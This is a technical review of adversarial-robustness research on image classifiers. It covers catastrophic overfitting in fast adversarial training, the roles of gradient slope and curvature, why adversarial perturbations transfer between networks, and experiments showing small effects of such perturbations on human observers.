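One-step training can fail suddenly, a collapse researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a network as it trained on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. At first the method worked, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

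To see what had changed, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the attack limit. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear within that limit and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It was 0.85 with random starting weights and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so FGSM is a good substitute for PGD early in training but not later.

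The same collapse occurred in a tiny network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that also amplified pixel noise. Its output on a clean image was mostly negative, so the ReLUs behind it were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradients at the image and at a noisy copy therefore came from different units. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

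*Fast is better than free* had reported that FGSM training works if each attack starts from a random point near the image, reaching 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 after six minutes of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start only raises the largest perturbation limit at which training works from 6/255 to 9/255. They argue that it helps by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps the attack where the linear approximation is more accurate. When they stopped training before the collapse, ordinary FGSM training gave 36.35% robust accuracy and the random start gave 45.60%. Shortening the step from 8/255 to 7/255, without a random start, gave 45.35%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start helps a network recover after a collapse. FGSM training without a random start also produced a robust network when the researchers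 switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse.

A direct test is to preserve local linearity and see whether the collapse still happens. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment, and FGSM training then didn't collapse at any perturbation limit they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) prevented the collapse by adding noise to the training images, and attributes this to improved local linearity. These interventions are good evidence that losing local linearity causes the collapse.

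In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the event at a much finer scale. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the training attack and PGD had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the way, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Training therefore has almost no signal that would bring the weights back.

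A network using the running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. As a remedy, Pan reset the weights to this average whenever robustness dropped. This worked in every run of a training method that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, but failed with plain FGSM training.

Other papers describe the collapse by what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger pattern determines the output. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network forgets almost all the features that several classes share. Those features are of little use to a network that gets the label from the FGSM pattern. Both descriptions are compatible with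 the loss of local linearity.

### Robust networks have a straighter loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested the second prediction by measuring curvature, which is how quickly the input gradient changes as the image changes. After they trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for another 20 passes on adversarial examples, the curvature of its loss fell sharply. The next table shows its accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255.

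| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

A one-step attack on the robust network is almost as effective as a twenty-step attack. Goodfellow's 2014 explanation, which treats the loss as nearly linear, therefore fits the robust network better than the fragile one it was meant to explain.

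Adversarial training could have reduced the curvature as a side effect, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reduced it directly. They penalised

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where z is a direction of length 1 given by the signs of the gradient and h is a small distance. This discourages the gradient from changing but does not train the network to classify attacked images correctly. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 36.3% in one network and to 41.4% in a larger one, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 81.2% and 83.1%. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the gain, because an attack that uses no gradients did slightly worse than PGD. Qin and colleagues later measured 37.57% for a similar network under a stronger attack, so the improvement was real but somewhat smaller than first reported.

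Qin and colleagues started from a simple bound on how much an attacker can change the loss:

|L(x + η) − L(x)| ≤ |ηᵀ∇ₓL(x)| + γ

The first term on the right is the change due to slope, and γ is the error of the linear prediction. Penalising both gave 52.81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training of the same design. On ImageNet at 4/255, it gave 47.0% instead of 39.7%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255 on ImageNet, it gave no advantage, and every method scored below 8%. These were leading results in 2019, but the CIFAR-10 figure is far below the current record.

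A smaller experiment by the same group is more informative about the cause. Adversarial training with only two gradient steps per image produced a network with 0% robust accuracy. When the researchers instead used the two steps to find γ, and penalised it but not the slope, robust accuracy reached 44.50%.

### Slope and curvature

An example with a single input shows how linearity can both help and hurt. Suppose the loss must rise by 0.6 before the network changes its answer, and that changing the input by r raises it by

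slope × r + ½ × curvature × r²

The attacker may change the input by up to 0.08 in the direction of the slope.

| Slope | Curvature | Smallest change that fools the network | Result at a limit of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | fooled |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | safe |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | safe |
| 10 | 100 | 0.048 | fooled |
| 10 | −100 | none | safe |

The first two functions are both linear, but one tolerates a change ten times as large as the other does. Adding upward curvature to the gentle slope reduces the tolerable change from 0.60 to 0.10, which is why removing such curvature makes a network more robust. Downward curvature increases the tolerable change. In the last row, the loss rises by at most 0.5 and then falls, so no change in this direction fools the network.

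In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended units whose response levels off, as in the last row, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues removed upward curvature. Both changes make a function safer, although the first makes it less linear and the second makes it more linear. Downward curvature is hard to rely on with thousands of pixels, because the loss would have to level off in every direction open to the attacker. After one-step training, for example, it can level off along the gradient but remain steep in other directions.

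For real images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a similar rule for the 2-norm. If a quadratic approximation holds and the largest curvature ν is positive, the smallest successful perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

where g is the input gradient and c is the rise in loss needed to change the answer. This bound falls as either the slope or the curvature grows. It is exact when the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

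Part of the disagreement also comes from measuring different functions. The 2014 derivation concerns linear class scores, whereas the later experiments made the loss more linear, and the loss is a curved function of those scores. For example, if a two-class linear classifier's activation favours the correct class by 2 and an attacker lowers it by 4, the logistic loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, but extrapolating from its slope at the original image gives only 0.60. By Qin and colleagues' measure this loss is strongly nonlinear, although the classifier is exactly linear. Gradient alignment would still be 1, its maximum, because the gradient changes in size but not direction.

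A penalty on γ therefore also discourages steep linear scores. Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this for the usual classification loss. If the network gives the correct class probability p, the slope term is at most

√( (2/p) × (γ + e) )

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and a negligible e, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.47 within the attack limit. This explains how training for local linearity alone could make a network robust, since for this loss it also forces the slope down.

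Durgule's results confirm that aligned gradients are not the same as robustness. In attacks with a limit of 0.1, the average cosine between successive gradients at the start was 0.758 for a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and only 0.198 for one trained at ε = 0.2, though their robust accuracies were almost equal, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At a limit of 0.2, the accuracies were far apart, at 8.35% and 68.24%, but the cosines come from the attacks at 0.1. The results show that a robust network can have poorly aligned gradients, but not that poor alignment improves robustness. The cosine also ignores the gradient's size, and the gradient's direction hardly matters where the loss is almost flat.

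Steepness may not be the whole explanation in larger systems either. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on models that describe images tend to shift internal signals towards the directions that later layers amplify least. An attack can therefore also work by weakening useful information.

### Linear over what distance

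A defender of the 2014 argument could reply that it concerned longer distances than these experiments cover. Goodfellow and colleagues called for models "whose behavior is more locally stable". A robust network has to be fairly flat near each image and change its answer somewhere between images of different classes. It must therefore bend, but it can do so farther from each image than the attacker is allowed to move. On this reading, a robust network can be less linear overall and still have a straighter loss close to each image.

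The RBF results only partly support this reply. The RBF network had little confidence in its mistakes, but FGSM still fooled it on more than half the digits. The reply also leaves a problem with the original argument, because FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within ε, and at that distance the fragile networks were more curved than the robust ones. The 2014 claim therefore holds only in part. Ordinary networks are too steep, and they are close enough to linear for a single gradient to expose much of the weakness. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that gradient size predicts vulnerability to very small changes.

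To find out how much of the vulnerability comes from slope, researchers could take each image and divide the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by the sum of the absolute values of that gap's gradient. The smallest result across rivals is the max-norm perturbation that would fool the network if its scores were exactly linear. They could then compare it with the smallest perturbation that strong attacks find. If the two were close for ordinary networks, slope would account for most of the vulnerability, but if the attacks found a much smaller perturbation, curvature would matter more.

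A training experiment could test the same question by varying slope and curvature separately. Some networks would have the same slope relative to their score gaps but different curvature, and others would have the same curvature but different slopes. Measuring slope and curvature on the scores would avoid the curvature that the loss adds. Existing penalties that straighten the loss can't separate the two causes, because they also make it less steep.

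## Why the same perturbation fools different networks but rarely people

Slope and curvature describe one network at a time, so they can't explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. The rival accounts make different predictions about this transfer. If the linear explanation is right, networks trained for the same task have similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights also lines up with the others'. If adversarial examples come from fragile predictive patterns, transfer should be strongest between networks that have learned the same patterns. Concentration of measure places errors close to every image, but it doesn't explain why two networks would make the same ones. Perturbations that exploit faults unique to one network, such as leftover starting weights, shouldn't transfer.

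People provide a further test, because they learned to recognise cats and dogs without the networks' training images or training methods.

### A linear pattern that networks share

Two linear classifiers don't have to be very similar for a perturbation to transfer. Suppose all their weights have the same magnitude, and their signs match for 60% of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph. A perturbation made for the first classifier pushes the second one's activation in the intended direction on 60% of the values and in the opposite direction on 40%, so it keeps 20% of its effect. If each weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each value changes by one storage level, the perturbation moves the second classifier's activation by 1.2 instead of 5.9. That is about 78 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

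Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that different networks often agree on the wrong class because they all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier, they argued, changes little when trained on different parts of the data. To test this, they made adversarial digits with a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, softmax regression and an RBF network. Softmax regression gave the same wrong answer on 54.6% of the digits that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network did so on 16.0%. Much of this gap arises because the two models make mistakes at different rates. When only digits that both compared models misclassified are counted, softmax regression matched the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

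Guessing at random among the nine wrong classes would give 11% agreement. The baseline is probably higher, because networks favour some classes. When the researchers fed the maxout network random noise, it classified 45.3% of its false detections as a 5 and none as an 8. Still, 84.6% is high agreement between a deep network and a model with no hidden layer, which suggests that many of the deep network's errors follow a linear pattern.

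The RBF network is harder to explain this way. It also matched softmax regression's wrong class 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues infer that it too behaves partly linearly. But the agreement could come from the digits, since almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes or all of those that transfer, and claim only that a significant proportion fit it.

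In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, including Goodfellow, found a linear pattern of this kind in the data itself. They took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, and shifted every digit along it towards the other class by a 2-norm of 4. They used no model to find this perturbation, yet it cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Some of the altered digits show a faint trace of the other digit, but people can still read them easily. An accurate classifier for this task can hardly avoid using the difference between the averages, so different classifiers share at least this weakness, although the convolutional network depended on it least.

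### How many directions transfer

If a network is close to linear, a perturbation at an angle to its gradient has less effect than one along it, but making the perturbation longer can compensate. If an attacker may use perturbations k times as long as the shortest one that works, up to k² mutually perpendicular directions will work.

Tramèr and colleagues used this rule to count the directions that fool pairs of MNIST networks. They allowed perturbations with a 2-norm of 5, or about 46 storage levels per pixel if every pixel changes equally. The table gives averages per digit. The last two columns show how often random mixtures of the directions succeeded.

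| Networks | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second | Mixtures that fool the first | Mixtures that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Adversarial examples for these networks therefore fill broad regions, and the regions of two networks overlap, though much less for the convolutional pair. The number of adversarial directions also depends on the generous limit on perturbation size, since halving that limit would leave a linear network with a quarter as many.

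The two networks' decision boundaries were also close together. For a fully connected network, the boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64 from the digit in the direction of an adversarial example, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first one's. A perturbation slightly longer than needed to cross the first boundary therefore crosses the second too. When the second network was trained with an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew only to 0.63, so a perturbation of length 5 would still easily cross both boundaries.

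Perturbations that barely cross the first network's decision boundary should transfer less well. Tramèr and colleagues tried another search that stayed within the region where the first network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of the digits, but only 17% of these fooled the second network, compared with 95% for an ordinary gradient step, probably because the restricted search found smaller perturbations. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* points out that one attack can seem to transfer better simply because it changes the image more, so the paper trims every perturbation to the same max norm before comparing attacks.

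### One perturbation for many photographs

A two-class linear classifier has the same worst direction for every image, so a single perturbation should work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found such perturbations for deep ImageNet networks. Their method goes through 10,000 training photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a photograph, it adds the smallest change that moves the photograph across the decision boundary, then caps the total change at 10 storage levels per value. They added the finished perturbation to 50,000 new photographs and counted how often a network's answer changed.

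| Network used to make the perturbation | Success on that network | Success on five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in their number of layers, and a perturbation made for either fooled the other on about 73% of photographs. The rates between less similar networks were mostly lower. All six networks tested were trained on ImageNet, so the training images alone can't explain why the rates differ.

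To find out why one perturbation works so widely, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs. Most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 main directions fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length. If the decision boundaries near different photographs had unrelated orientations, a universal perturbation would have to be about ten times as long as theirs.

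This geometric explanation concerns the boundaries that training produces, not high-dimensional space in general. It only partly fits the linear account, because an exactly linear two-class classifier would have a single shared direction, whereas these networks have many. The correlated boundaries explain why a perturbation works on different photographs, but not why different networks have similar boundaries.

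### Networks that learn the same patterns

Ilyas and colleagues attribute that similarity to fragile patterns in the photographs, and tested the idea on five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-rule relabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on real photographs. They also tested adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 on ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. These examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the relabelled images.

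The shared-pattern account predicts this relationship, but five designs are a small sample. The relationship might also arise because designs that resemble ResNet-50 both learn more easily from its perturbations and share its accidental flaws.

Nakkiran's examples, built to fool one network and not its copies, help to distinguish these possibilities. Crawford and colleagues used the same method to build two relabelled training sets, one with random targets and one with targets set by a fixed rule. Networks trained on the first set classified 11.3% of real photographs correctly, and those trained on the second 7.8%. Both results are close to guessing and far below those from training on ordinary PGD perturbations. A new network therefore learns something about real photographs from perturbations that transfer, but almost nothing from those that don't. If transfer came only from useless flaws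 that networks share, the transferring perturbations should have been equally useless for training.

Tramèr and colleagues also showed that transfer can fail when two fragile models rely on different patterns. A linear and a quadratic classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s were both over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel predicts the class alone, so the linear classifier can't use them, but their product predicts it perfectly. After training on the altered images, both classifiers were still easy to fool, but attacks on the quadratic classifier changed the two pixels, attacks on the linear one changed the rest of the digit, and neither kind transferred.

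Transfer also depends on the size of the perturbation. In the 2026 measurements by Crawford and colleagues, attacks that fooled an ordinary network but left its copies unaffected almost disappeared at a perturbation size of 8/255. The researchers also plotted the loss for the wrong label around a few images. Around an adversarial example that didn't transfer, this loss formed a sharp dip, so a slight random change would raise it again. Around one that did transfer, it was about as smooth as the loss for the correct label around an ordinary photograph. The copies had the same design and training data, which makes transfer easier, so attacks probably carry over to unrelated designs less often.

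### People with little time to look

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks also transfer to people. They asked 38 people to sort photographs into cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing.

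The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 storage levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People could notice them, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original object. The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and used a layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture away from its centre. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping it preserves its size and texture but breaks its match with the picture. On two networks outside the group of ten, the attack succeeded 57–89% of the time, and the upside-down version at most 1.5%.

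Counting each person once for every pair of classes they sorted gives 91 comparisons. Accuracy was lower on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones in 69 of them, and lower than on the upside-down controls in 61. If the perturbation's match with the picture made no difference, that 61 should be about 45. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control. Its experiment had the same numbers of people and the same classes, and the data are probably the same.

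The perturbation may have caused some of these errors by hiding useful parts of the picture. When 50 other people sorted cats and dogs without a time limit, they still got 13.5% of attacked pictures wrong, against 8.9% of controls. A second test by Elsayed and colleagues avoids this problem by making both answers wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". With the perturbation limit slightly larger, at 40 levels, they chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. A perturbation that only hid the aeroplane would not be expected to make people favour "dog".

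### People with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used perturbations of 2 to 16 storage levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose between them just by identifying it. In the table, the bias is the percentage of choices that favoured the image the attack had pushed towards the named class, minus 50 percentage points. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

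| The two versions | Participants | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more catlike to networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5–7 points |

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was present even at 2 levels. In the third design, people followed a 2-level perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make it did so on 85.3%. Someone who followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest would reach 52%, and the equivalent figure for the network is 71%. When participants had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

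Earlier studies disagreed about whether people and networks interpret adversarial images similarly. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people predicted the network's label for many kinds of image, including television static, handwritten digits and photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement and attributed much of it to educated guesses based on colour and the few answers offered. Agreement fell to near chance when the study controlled for such factors.

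The third design in the table answers part of this objection. People saw the same pair of images whether the question was about cats or trucks, and their choices changed with the question. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain that change. People might still have guessed from faint shapes or textures, but the perturbation would have added those too.

### What a small human effect favours

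A perturbation that exploits faults found only in networks might make a picture harder for people to recognise, but it should not make the picture look more like a cat to them. The human results therefore count against such faults as the source of these perturbations. Concentration of measure doesn't predict the results either. Ford and colleagues' argument implies that people should misclassify some images close to most pictures, but not necessarily the same images that a network misclassifies. The linear explanation allows for a small effect on people if human vision responds slightly to the same directions, but it gives no reason to expect one.

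Shared patterns best explain the direction of the effect. A perturbation towards "cat" contains weak evidence of a cat, and networks give that evidence far more weight than people do. It is less clear whether the shared patterns are the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people chose perturbations from self-attention networks over those from convolutional networks at rates 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The self-attention perturbations contained stronger edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with edge strength. Participants may therefore have responded to faint traces of ordinary shapes, similar to the weak robust features that Goh found in the relabelled images.

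Both human studies made their perturbations with groups of networks, which favours patterns that many networks share, so an ordinary attack on a single network probably affects people even less.

The experiments also don't show that people are robust. An attacker can't compute a gradient for a brain, so every attack on people has been a transfer attack. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections might make people robust when they have time to look. But they also suggest that people might still be highly vulnerable, and that attacks made with networks lacking such connections might just transfer badly. Other differences could matter too, since people see objects move in three dimensions and use vision for much more than naming them.

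### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Researchers could repeat the unhurried test with ordinary PGD perturbations and with perturbations of the same size built not to transfer between networks. If shared patterns cause the human effect, only the PGD perturbations should bias people's choices. A third kind of perturbation could raise an ordinary network's score for "cat" while leaving an adversarially trained network's score unchanged. If these perturbations still made pictures look more catlike, people would be responding to some of the same fragile patterns as ordinary networks. If the effect disappeared, faint robust features would be the better explanation.

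The linear and shared-pattern accounts are hard to separate with ordinary photographs, because similar weights may result from learning the same patterns. Researchers could use the artificial pixel pairs instead, training two deep networks on images in which only the product of two pixels predicts the class, then attacking one network and testing the perturbations on the other. No linear classifier can detect this pattern, so transfer between the two networks would show that a shared pattern is enough to cause transfer without a shared linear component.
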